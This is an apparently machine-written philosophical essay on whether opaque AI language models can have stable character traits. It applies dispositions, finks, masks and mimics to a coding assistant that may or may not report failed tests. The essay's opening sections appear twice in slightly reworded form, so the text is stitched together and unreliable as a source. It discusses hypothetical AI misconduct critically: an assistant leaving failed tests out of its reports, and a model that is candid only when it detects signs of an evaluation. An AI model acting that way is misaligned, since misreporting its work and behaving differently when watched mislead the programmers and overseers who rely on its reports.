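# Attributing stable character to AI models whose inner causes are unknown

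## What it means to say that an AI model has a character

People who build, test and use AI language models often describe them with words for human character. They call one model honest and another sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. A language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, by calculating with billions of numbers. Its developers did not choose those numbers by hand, and nobody can yet give an understandable explanation of how they lead to the model's answers. So these words describe something whose inner causes are mostly unknown. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked what such descriptions mean and what would justify them, both for people and for materials, as when we call glass fragile or sugar soluble.

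Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a fault in a program that calculates invoices. The assistant writes a patch (a small change to the code) and runs the program's tests, one of which fails. It then writes a closing message. The message might mention the failed test, or it might describe the patch and leave the failure out, in which case the programmer has no reason to look further and puts the patch to use. Suppose also that programmers who have worked with this assistant for months have nearly always seen the first kind of message, and one of them says, "This model is honest about its mistakes." That remark could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Knowing how the assistant came to write such messages helps to tell these meanings apart.

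### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does a little better. A language model's task at this stage is mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of writing. A base model could continue the story of the failed patch with either a frank message or an evasive one, since people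 have written both.

Post-training narrows this down. Developers may train the base model further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. These rewards don't necessarily favour candour. A human rater might prefer either the closing message that admits the failed test or the cheerful one, and a check that covers only whether the code passes doesn't reward admitting that it fails.

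Nobody in this process has to write a rule, such as "if a test fails, mention it", that the finished program then executes. Developers do write sentences like that, but the model receives them as training material or as text in its prompt, and how it interprets them is also learned. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes the general point that programmers give the patterns a network has picked up labels that seem useful, without really knowing how the patterns came about.

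The product that a customer uses contains more than the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The system also includes a system prompt, which is text that the company offering the product places before whatever the user types. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, an account of tests at the AI company OpenAI, describe a case in which a developer instructs the model that it is "HaikuBot" and must answer everything with a single haiku. A user then asks for three haiku to choose from. The correct response, by the company's standards, is one haiku. The developer's two-sentence instruction governs every later reply without changing the weights. If a company sold our coding assistant with the instruction "keep closing messages short and positive", the assistant might mention failed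 tests less often.

A model's output also depends on chance. The network calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with older rule-based programs, which always return the same output for the same input. Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the closing message mentions the failure, given the weights and the context *c*, which includes the system prompt, the request, the code and the test results. If *p*(*c*) is 0.95, twenty runs with the same context will produce, on average, one message that leaves the failure out, and a single conversation is only one such run. Most statements about what a model "does" are about *p*(*c*) and how it changes with *c*.

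### Three things called opacity

People often call systems like this "black boxes", but they use the term for largely unrelated situations.

One reason a model's inner causes are unknown is commercial secrecy. Many companies keep their models' weights private and let customers send in text and get text back. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out a classification of opacity by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who called this kind, which disclosure would end, intentional concealment.

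Disclosing a model's weights would not by itself explain its behaviour. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and read every number in it without learning why the assistant mentions failed tests. Burrell attributed this opacity to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of mathematical dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. She also listed technical illiteracy, which a course of study can cure, though no course yet cures the mismatch. *Brokerage in the Black Box* goes further and treats this opacity as a lasting feature of large networks. That is a forecast about what researchers will manage to find out, and the argument about character does not depend on it, because it requires only that the explanation is missing now.

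The training history poses a third difficulty. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), it may be that nobody knows which elements of a trained system come from direct human input, which follow logically from that input and which are statistical patterns from the data. Even complete records might not help much. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) likens training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, in which small initial differences can grow large, effects feed back on their causes, and the influence of one part depends on the state of the others. There may therefore be no short answer to which training examples made the assistant candid. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge, between opacity about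 *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it learns.

The unexplained parameters matter most when we attribute character to a model. A model is opaque in this sense when people can read all its parameters but cannot yet explain its behaviour from them in terms they understand. If the company published everything, more people could look for grounds for the programmer's remark about honesty, but the remark would be no better founded than before. A full training history would be useful evidence of where the candour came from, but we call colleagues honest without knowing how they grew up. Ignorance about the parameters is more serious because we can't tell whether one thing in the network produces all the candid messages or a dozen unrelated habits happen to agree.

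### A definition, and a quarrel over the word

*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, defines character without referring to its inner causes, as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that affects, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. On this definition, an AI system's character depends on its system prompt and any output filters as well as its weights, and a group of AIs that works as one unit can also have a character. The character does not have to resemble a human one. An AI that rigidly followed a fixed list of rules would have a character, and so would a coding assistant that mechanically listed every failed test.

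When the essay appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *AI character is a big deal*, a commenter named J Bostock objected to the word "character". He wrote that the definition is so broad that "values", "goals" or "utility function" could replace the word and the essay would read the same. Yet the essay's examples are about honesty, obedience and other familiar traits, and it takes encouragement from "character training", which in his view only makes sense if models generalise in the way that human trait words suggest. That is a substantial claim about how the systems work inside, and he thought the definition assumed it without saying so. Without the word "character", he could find two theses in the essay. He found the first, that the ways AIs act will be important, trivial, and the second, that the concepts we use for differences between people often fit AIs as well, strong and unsupported.

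The authors replied that they did mean the word broadly. They didn't want to assume that a system optimises hard for some well-specified criterion, as "utility function" would suggest, or that it judges actions by their consequences, as "goals" (and to a lesser degree "values") would suggest. They wrote that "AI behavioural dispositions" would have done just as well but was less catchy.

As a defence of the definition this seems to me sufficient, and Bostock's complaint survives it.

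## What it means to say that an AI model has a character

People who build, test and use AI language models often describe them in words for human character. They call one model honest and another sycophantic, meaning that it flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A language model is a program that produces text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, by calculating with billions of numbers. Its developers did not choose those numbers by hand, and nobody can yet use them to explain, in terms a person could follow, why the model gives the answers it gives. The character words therefore describe something whose inner causes are mostly unknown. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked what it means to call a person honest, glass fragile or sugar soluble, and what would justify doing so.

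Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to fix a fault in a program that calculates invoices. The assistant writes a patch (a small change to the code) and runs the program's tests, one of which fails. Its closing message might mention the failed test. Or it might describe only the patch, in which case the programmer has no reason to look further and puts the patch to use. Suppose also that programmers who have worked with this assistant for months have nearly always seen it disclose such failures. One of them says, "This model is honest about its mistakes." The remark could mean several things, some of them much harder to establish than others. Knowing how the assistant came to write such messages helps to distinguish these meanings.

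### Where the behaviour comes from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training sets these weights in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. A language model's task is mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which can continue almost any kind of writing. It could continue the story of the failed patch with either a frank message or an evasive one, since people have written both.

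Post-training narrows this down. Developers may train the base model further on examples they have selected, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. These rewards need not favour candour. A human rater might prefer either the closing message that admits the failed test or the cheerful one, and a check that tests only whether the code passes gives no credit for admitting that it doesn't.

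Nobody in this process has to write a rule, such as "if a test fails, mention it", that the finished program then executes. Developers do write sentences like that, but the model receives them as training material or input text, and it has also learned how to respond to them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes the general point that the programmer gives useful labels to the patterns a network has picked up, but does not really know how those patterns came about.

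The product that a customer uses contains more than the weights. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. One part of such a system is the system prompt, a text that the company offering the product places ahead of whatever the user types. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), an account of tests at the AI company OpenAI, gives an example in which a developer's message tells the model that it is "HaikuBot" and must answer everything with a single haiku. A user then asks for three haiku to choose from. The correct response, by OpenAI's standards, is one haiku. The developer's short instruction governs every later reply without changing the weights. Similarly, if a company sold the coding assistant with the instruction "keep closing messages short and positive", the assistant might mention failed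 tests less often.

A model's output also depends on chance, because the network gives a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with deterministic, rule-based programs, which always return the same output for the same input. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the closing message mentions the failure, given the weights and the context *c*, which includes the system prompt, the request, the code and the test results. If *p*(*c*) is 0.95, then twenty runs with the same context will produce, on average, one message that leaves the failure out. Each conversation is one random draw, but most statements about what a model "does" are about *p*(*c*) and how it changes with *c*.

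### Three things called opacity

People often call systems like this "black boxes", a term they use for largely unrelated situations.

One reason a model's inner causes are unknown is commercial secrecy. Many companies keep their models' weights private and let customers only send in text and get text back. Disclosing the weights would end this kind of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of opacity, in which she called this kind intentional concealment.

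Disclosing a model's parameters would not make them intelligible. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and read every number in it without learning why the assistant mentions failed tests. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between optimisation over very many mathematical dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Study can cure technical illiteracy, which she also listed as a source of opacity, but it cannot yet cure this mismatch. *Brokerage in the Black Box* goes further and treats the opacity as a lasting feature of large networks. The problem of character does not depend on that prediction about future research, because the explanation is missing now.

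People also call a model opaque because its training history is too large to trace. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), perhaps nobody knows which elements of a trained system come from direct human input, which follow logically from that input and which are statistical patterns from the data. Even complete records might not help much. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) likens training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, which involve feedback, are sensitive to context and tend to magnify small initial differences. There may therefore be no short answer to which training examples made the assistant candid. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a related distinction that Boge drew in 2022 between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about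 *what* it learns.

The unexplained parameters matter most for attributing character. A model is opaque in this sense when people can read all its parameters but cannot yet use them to explain its behaviour in terms they understand. If the company published everything, the programmer's remark about honesty would be no better founded, though more people could look for grounds. A full training history would be useful evidence of where the candour came from, but people call their colleagues honest without knowing how they grew up. Ignorance about the parameters is more serious because it leaves open whether one thing in the network produces all the candid messages or a dozen unrelated habits happen to produce similar results.

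### A definition, and a quarrel over the word

In *The importance of AI character*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character without referring to its inner causes. They call it "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that affects, among other things, how an agent deals with ethically significant situations involving choice, ambiguity or conflicting considerations. An AI system's character, on their view, depends on its system prompt and any output filters as well as its weights, and a group of AIs that works as one unit can have a character too. The character does not have to resemble a human one. An AI that rigidly followed a fixed list of rules would have a character, and so would a coding assistant that mechanically listed every failed test.

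When the essay appeared on the online forum LessWrong, under the title *AI character is a big deal*, a commenter named J Bostock objected to the word "character". Bostock wrote that the definition is so broad that one could substitute "values", "goals" or "utility function" and the essay would read the same. Yet the essay's examples are familiar traits such as honesty and obedience, and it presents "character training" as encouraging, which assumes that models generalise in the way that human trait words suggest. That is a substantial claim about how the systems work inside, and Bostock thought the definition tacitly included it. Without the word "character", Bostock saw two theses in the essay. The first, that the ways AIs act will be important, seemed fairly trivial to Bostock. The second, that the concepts people use for differences in human behaviour often fit AIs as well, seemed very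 strong and unsupported.

The authors replied that they did mean "character" broadly. They didn't want to assume that a system optimises hard for some well-specified criterion, as "utility function" would suggest, or that it judges actions by their consequences, as "goals" (and to a lesser degree "values") would suggest. They added that they could have written "AI behavioural dispositions", but it was less catchy.

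This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves much of the complaint unanswered. The word "honest" is less neutral about inner workings than the definition is. Someone who hears that the assistant is honest will expect it to admit when a test failed, when it could not open a file, and when an earlier answer of its own was wrong. The record about failed tests does not guarantee that these go together in a model, whether or not they do in people. Another participant in the discussion found Claude, Anthropic's model, much nicer to talk to than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but not noticeably "better behaved" at coding. This is one user's impression, not a test, but it is relevant because it concerns whether good conduct in one sort of situation carries over to another. Whether Bostock's strong thesis is true has to be investigated, probably trait by trait, because the choice of a word cannot settle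 it.

### What developers intend

Developers publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Such documents are good evidence of what a company is aiming for, but they don't show whether it has succeeded, as both companies acknowledge. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not claim that its models already behave this way perfectly. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then misbehave in a new situation. *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the description, because training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise".

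Guo and Wolfe measured the gap at OpenAI. They gave six of the company's models 596 short test conversations and had another model grade each answer against the Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise in real use. The prompts also leave out agentic settings, in which a model acts through tools. The coding assistant works in such a setting, so a high score on this test would only weakly support the programmer's remark.

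### Four claims of rising strength

"This model is honest about its mistakes" can mean any of four things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the model *usually does this*. In the requests programmers actually made, the closing message mentioned the failure in, say, nineteen cases out of twenty. Anyone with the records can check this by counting, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. The claim doesn't extend to next month's requests if they differ from last month's.

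The claim that the model *is disposed to do this* is about what it would do. It means that the probability *p*(*c*) is high across some range of contexts, including contexts nobody has tried, and that the tendency exists even when no patch is failing. This differs in kind from a higher count, because an assistant whose patches almost never fail, or whose system prompt forbids any mention of tests, might have the disposition and hardly ever show it. MacAskill and Davidson's definition is also about dispositions, but it requires them to be stable.

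Claiming that *a trait explains why* the model does this is a further step. Two assistants, A and B, could mention failed tests equally often, and continue to do so, for different reasons. A might have learned to repeat test results in its closing messages because post-training rewarded this, while B learned something more general that keeps its messages consistent with what happened during the task. The difference would show if each were asked to summarise a file it could not open. With no test results to repeat, A would invent a summary, while B would mention that the file would not open. A's record on failed tests was genuine, but honesty was the wrong explanation for it. OpenAI warns of this possibility when it describes right outputs for unintended reasons, and counting frank messages about patches could not have revealed it.

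The most demanding claim is that the model *has a virtue*. On stricter accounts, a virtue requires good reasons and sound judgement as well as reliable conduct. Anthropic hopes Claude will meet this standard. It wants Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because Claude has internalised good values, and not merely because Anthropic approves. Even B might not meet the standard. Its closing message could list forty harmless warnings and include among them the one failure that will put wrong amounts on the invoices. Every item would be accurate, but the programmer would still miss that failure. MacAskill and Davidson's rigid rule-follower, which has a character by their definition, could fail in the same way.

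## Dispositions and how they can be hidden or imitated

The claim that the coding assistant is disposed to mention failed tests covers what it would do in cases that may never arise. Philosophers worked out what such claims mean mostly through the examples of glass, sugar and electrical wire. The difficulties they found also arise with language models, often in a more practical form.

Early attempts tried to manage without the word "would". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a rule by which Rudolf Carnap tied the word "soluble" to an observation: if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule gives no verdict on a sugar lump that stays dry, and a similar rule would give none on an assistant whose patches always pass. Philosophers therefore turned to counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what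 would happen if something were the case. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed some form of what is now called the simple conditional analysis:

> *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* if it underwent *s*.

For glass, the stimulus is a blow and the response is breaking. For the assistant, the stimulus is a failed test and the response is a closing message that mentions it. The phrase "if and only if" means that everything with the disposition would give the response, and that nothing else would. A counterexample to either claim refutes the analysis.

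### Finks

C. B. Martin published counterexamples to both in 1994. He imagined a dead wire connected to a machine, the "electro-fink", which detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing touches the wire, it is dead and so not disposed to conduct, yet it would conduct if a conductor touched it. On a "reverse cycle", the machine makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct if a conductor touched it. In both cases the stimulus changes whether the wire has the disposition.

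The philosopher David Lewis accepted this refutation in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) and defended it against an objection about timing. The objection is that if the disposition vanishes at the instant of contact, the story involves strange physics, and if it lingers for a moment, the response should have time to occur. Lewis answered that many responses take a while. For example, if the response is a current that flows for long enough to electrocute someone, a fast circuit breaker can cut it off partway. The wire had the disposition when the contact began and lost it before the response was complete.

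Retraining could do the same to a model. Suppose an assistant starts a hundred-patch project disposed to report every failure. Customers give its reports low ratings, and each night the company retrains the model on the ratings. After the third report, the assistant stops reporting. It had the disposition when the project began, but it does not report every failure because its own reports triggered the retraining that removed the disposition. The reverse could also happen. An assistant that starts out hiding failures might draw a complaint on the first day, and retraining might then make it report nearly all the rest. Retraining takes too long to change a message already being written, so such finks matter for conduct over days or weeks.

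### Masks and antidotes

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird raised a different problem. A fragile glass packed in protective material would not break if someone struck it, because the packing blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking. The packing does not change the glass itself. Johnston called such a thing a masker, and Bird called it an antidote. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes Bird's definition of an antidote as something that breaks the causal chain leading to the response. One of Bird's examples is a nuclear pile that is disposed to chain-react but does not, because boron rods are in place.

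A system prompt that forbids any mention of errors masks a model's disposition to report them. The prompt does not change the weights, and if the company deletes the instruction, the model's closing messages mention failures again. Someone who can test only the finished product will see an assistant that never reports a failure, and cannot tell from this alone whether the model lacks the disposition or the prompt is masking it.

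Masks can also be partial. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn considers bubble wrap that lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. He argues that the wrap masks the glass's fragility even when the glass breaks anyway, because otherwise nobody could know whether the wrap was a mask until someone had dropped the glass. By the same reasoning, the instruction "keep closing messages short and positive" is a partial mask if it lowers the probability of a frank message from 0.95 to 0.70. It is then a mask even in conversations where the assistant does mention the failure.

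Turyn also distinguishes masking from chance. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Likewise, an assistant will occasionally leave the failure out of a message by chance, even when no prompt discourages it from reporting failures. For a programmer who sees only one such message, the cause could be a missing disposition, a masked one or chance. The obvious way to find out which is to run the assistant repeatedly, with and without the suspected mask.

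### Mimics

Lewis describes a case in which the response occurs without the disposition. When someone strikes a styrofoam dish, it makes a distinctive sound, and a character called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart. While he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if someone struck it, yet it does not seem fragile. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, repeats a simpler example from Toby Handfield and Bird, an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached. A blow would set off the grenade and break the pot, but the pot is not fragile either.

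The nearest equivalent for the coding assistant would be a separate program that appends the test results to every closing message. The programmer would learn of each failure even if the model's own text left it out. A mimic would be harder to notice if the model behaved well only when there were signs of a test, such as a folder named "benchmark". This is plausible, since *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cites an experiment in which models identified transcripts of evaluations more often than chance. Such an assistant might write a thousand frank messages in the laboratory and none for customers. It would have a real disposition to mention failures when the task looks like a test, but this only imitates the broader disposition the programmer means when calling the model honest about its mistakes.

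Something that produces an effect indirectly may still have the disposition, rather than merely mimic it. Lewis points out that HIV does not itself stop the processes that keep a person alive. It weakens the body's defences, and other infections then kill the patient, but people still call the virus lethal. "Fragile" seems to apply only to things that break in a direct and standard way, whereas "lethal" also covers indirect killing. Similarly, the appended test results mean that the *product* discloses its failures, which may be all that a customer needs. But "This model is honest about its mistakes" is more like "fragile", because its truth depends partly on how the words came to be in the message.

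### Adding a causal basis

Lewis thought the simple analysis was still a good rule of thumb, since fragile things mostly do break when someone strikes them. To turn it into a correct analysis he brought in the inside of the thing. When a blow breaks a glass, the blow and some property of the glass cause the breaking together. He called this property *B*, the causal basis of the fragility. He required it to be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the glass itself and does not consist in how the glass stands to its surroundings. Without some refinements, his analysis is this:

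> *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *x* underwent *s* and kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* together would cause *x* to give *r*.

The most important refinement is that *B* must include everything inside *x* that helps cause the response. Otherwise, a glass with only half of the necessary structure would already count as fragile if striking it would supply the other half.

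This deals with finks. A live wire on the reverse cycle has some property, say free electrons, and would conduct if it kept that property while a conductor touched it, so it counts as live. The dead wire has no such property to keep, so it counts as dead, whatever the machine would do to it. For the assistant, the question is what it would do if the nightly retraining did not remove the relevant property. Anyone with the weights can test this by saving a copy before the project starts and running the copy with training switched off.

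A network's weights need not change for it to produce an answer, so freezing them stops the retraining without also stopping the response. Nobody could do the same with a glass. Lewis considered holding the *whole* intrinsic character of the glass fixed and rejected the idea, because a glass that could not bend or vibrate would not break.

The repair still fails for masks and mimics because, as Schlosser explains, it works by keeping the basis in place, and masks and mimics leave the basis unchanged. The packed glass would keep its structure when struck and still not break. The styrofoam dish would keep the structure that produces the sound, and that structure would be one of the causes of its breaking, so the dish wrongly counts as disposed to break. Similarly, the assistant whose prompt forbids mentioning errors could keep all its weights and still not mention the failed test.

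Lewis replied that such cases require describing the stimulus or the response more carefully. A poison is a substance that kills someone who swallows it *without its antidote*, and a fragile thing is one that breaks *by a direct and standard process*. He thought these corrections concern the words "poison" and "fragile", not dispositions in general. One could similarly describe the assistant as disposed to mention failed tests when nothing in the prompt discourages it.

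But prompts can discourage it in countless ways. A prompt might forbid bad news, limit the message to ten words, require a haiku or falsely state that the customer already knows about the failure. Turyn reports Stephen Mumford's objection that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could list every exception. Replacing the list with "provided that nothing interferes" doesn't help if we can identify interference only by asking what stops the disposition from showing. According to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, the analysis then becomes circular, because it relies on the notion it was supposed to explain.

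Sungho Choi's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids the list by appealing to ordinary conditions, as judged by people who have the concept. Packing material is not part of the ordinary conditions for fragility, so the packed glass is still fragile. He accepts that if packing became common enough to be part of those conditions, the glass would no longer count as fragile. Most people share a sense of what is ordinary for glass, but they have much less basis for judging what is ordinary for coding assistants, because one company may use a long system prompt and another none at all. And if every company used the prompt that forbids mention of errors, Choi's proposal would imply that the model is not disposed to report failures, even though deleting one sentence would bring the reports back. That seems wrong as a description of the model, though it may be right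 for the products.

### Ordinary chance

Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that the conditional analyses fail even without sorcerers, grenades or special machines. Take a glass that has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, but it is false that it *would* break if someone struck it, because it might survive. Lewis's appeal to a causal basis does not help. If someone strikes the glass and it survives, the blow and the structure of the glass did not jointly cause it to break, so on Lewis's analysis it was not disposed to break.

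Language models are nearly always in the position of this glass. If *p*(*c*) is 0.95, the assistant would probably mention the failure, but it might not. Adding "probably" to the simple analysis does not fix it, as Hájek shows. A glass might be delicate nearly everywhere but have one small strong spot. A blow would almost certainly break the glass unless it landed on that spot, where it would almost certainly do no damage. The probability of breaking depends on where the blow lands, so no single probability describes the response to "a blow". Similarly, the assistant might mention 99% of failures in most contexts but almost none when thousands of lines of test output follow the line that reports the failure.

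### A proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replaced the single conditional with a great many. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the proposal that they developed in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), it comes to this:

> *x* is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* would give *r* in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it undergoes *s*.

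Each case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything that causally affects the response. For a falling glass, this includes the height, the angle and the hardness of the floor. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the descriptions must be maximally specific. What counts as a suitable proportion depends on the stimulus and on the context in which someone makes the claim.

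This analysis makes sense of comparisons. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of cases, whereas a single conditional is only true or false. The analysis also allows for rare interference. A glass would still break in most cases even if packing material protected it in a few, and the assistant would still mention most failures even if the prompt forbade it in a few deployments.

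Chance still needs some care. Hájek thinks that dispositions like his 90% glass are a problem for this analysis too, because even a complete description of the blow may leave the outcome open. For language models there is a fairly simple way round this. The software that chooses among possible continuations usually relies on a number generator that starts from a value called a seed. If the description of a case includes the seed, the outcome is settled, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. The share of seeds that lead to a frank message is then *p*(*c*), and the strength of the disposition over a whole range of contexts is a weighted average:

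> *D* = Σ *w*(*c*) × *p*(*c*)

Here *w*(*c*) is the weight given to context *c*, and the weights add up to 1.

A further difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and it is hard to define a proportion of an infinite set without a non-arbitrary way of measuring it. A language model has a finite, though enormous, number of possible contexts, because its inputs are limited in length and use a fixed set of symbols. But counting them all equally would be useless, since nearly all are gibberish. Somebody has to choose how much each context counts, and that choice can decide whether a claim about the model's disposition is true.

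Suppose the assistant mentions 95% of failures in short tasks and 60% in long ones. Two firms use it for different work:

| | Share of failures in short tasks | Share of failures in long tasks | Failures mentioned overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 88% |
| Second firm | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 67% |

The two firms have the same assistant. If "disposed to report failures" requires a proportion of at least 80%, the statement is true for the first firm's mix and false for the second's. It switches between true and false when about 57% of failures occur in short tasks. The mix can also reverse comparisons between assistants. Another assistant that mentions 80% of failures in tasks of any length would be less disposed to report them than this one on the first firm's mix, and more disposed on the second's.

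Because the stimulus is a failed test, the weights also have to reflect where failures occur, which may differ from where the work is. Suppose a third firm gives the assistant 800 short tasks and 200 long ones, and tests fail in 5% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. The assistant mentions 38 of the 40 failures in short tasks and 48 of the 80 in long ones, which is 86 out of 120, or 72%. Someone who weighted by tasks instead of failures would have expected 88%.

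The weights given to different contexts also determine whether a mimic goes unnoticed. If every context in a sample contains signs of a test, an assistant that is frank only in tests will get a perfect score. The contexts in which it would say nothing have a weight of zero, so more runs of the same kind will never reveal them. The claim that a model is disposed to report failures is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which cases it covers and how much each counts.

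The word "suitable" also leaves room for choice. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes can count as disposed to attack when provoked, even if they attack less than half the time, provided the speaker is comparing them with much more docile snakes. An assistant that mentioned 40% of its failures might similarly count as disposed to mention them if its rivals mentioned 5%, though few people would call it honest on those grounds.

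### Whether dispositions must be intrinsic

Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things that are exactly alike inside and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of one glass and has resolved to cast a protective spell on it if anyone ever strikes it. Until then the glass is exactly like the others from its production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too. In another of his examples, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible belongs to the brother.

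According to Park, Johnston and George Molnar also hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick denies it. In *The metaphysics of dispositions*, McKitrick uses vulnerability as her example. Something vulnerable is susceptible to harm, even if nothing is harming it now. A village can become vulnerable to flooding because a dam upstream has weakened, even if nothing in the village changes. Park argues against her definition and her examples, but Hájek reaches a similar view with a different argument. He writes that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact duplicate of it in a vacuum is not.

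Whether dispositions can be extrinsic affects how we describe language model behaviour that depends on a system prompt. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the weights. One company's prompt contains the instruction "list every failed test", and the other's contains "never mention errors". If dispositions are intrinsic, both copies have the same dispositions. Each is disposed to list failures under the first instruction and to omit them under the second. If dispositions can be extrinsic, we can say that the first company's copy is disposed to report failures and the second company's is not, even though the copies are internally identical. Hájek offers two ways to account for the surroundings. One is to include them in the stimulus, as happens when the context *c* includes the prompt. The other is to treat the thing and its surroundings as a single system, so that the disposition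 belongs to the weights and the prompt together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Lewis's treatment of masks fits badly with his view that dispositions are intrinsic. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when someone strikes it without the packing, then it is not disposed to break when struck. But an identical glass with no packing is, so the two glasses would differ in disposition despite being intrinsically the same. Likewise, a copy of the model under the forbidding prompt would lack a disposition that an identical copy with no prompt has.

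All these descriptions can agree on every message that either copy would send, so the dispute is partly about how to label the same behaviour. The choice still matters in practice because people use such descriptions to predict what will happen elsewhere. A programmer at the first company may say "this model reports its failures", move to a firm that uses the same model without the instruction, and expect the same reports. If the reports depended on the instruction, the programmer was crediting the model alone with something that the model and the prompt did together. The first company's copy is a little like Willie, but Willie's brother can act without him, whereas an instruction has no effect unless the model is disposed to follow it. It is a further question whether the character belongs to the weights alone, the weights with their prompt, or something else.

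### A basis that nobody can yet describe

People correctly called glass fragile long before anyone knew about chemical bonds. Lewis's analysis explains how they could be right, since it requires the glass to have some property that would combine with a blow to cause breaking, but doesn't require anyone to know what that property is. The property may also differ from one fragile thing to another. Lewis assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, which McKitrick disputes, and philosophers disagree about whether a disposition causes anything beyond what its basis causes. Neither dispute implies that anyone must know the basis for a thing to have the disposition.

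We would look for the basis of a language model's disposition in its weights, though nobody can yet say which features of them produce the frank closing messages. The assistant can still be disposed to write such messages, just as glass was fragile before anyone understood its chemistry. People knew that glass was fragile because they had seen it dropped, knocked and stepped on in many different circumstances.

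## Character traits and virtues as properties whose nature is partly unknown

People ask whether someone was honest for the right reason, a question they don't ask about a glass that breaks. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because an inspector is watching hands over the same coins as an honest one, but most people would hesitate to call him honest because the word partly concerns how the conduct comes about.

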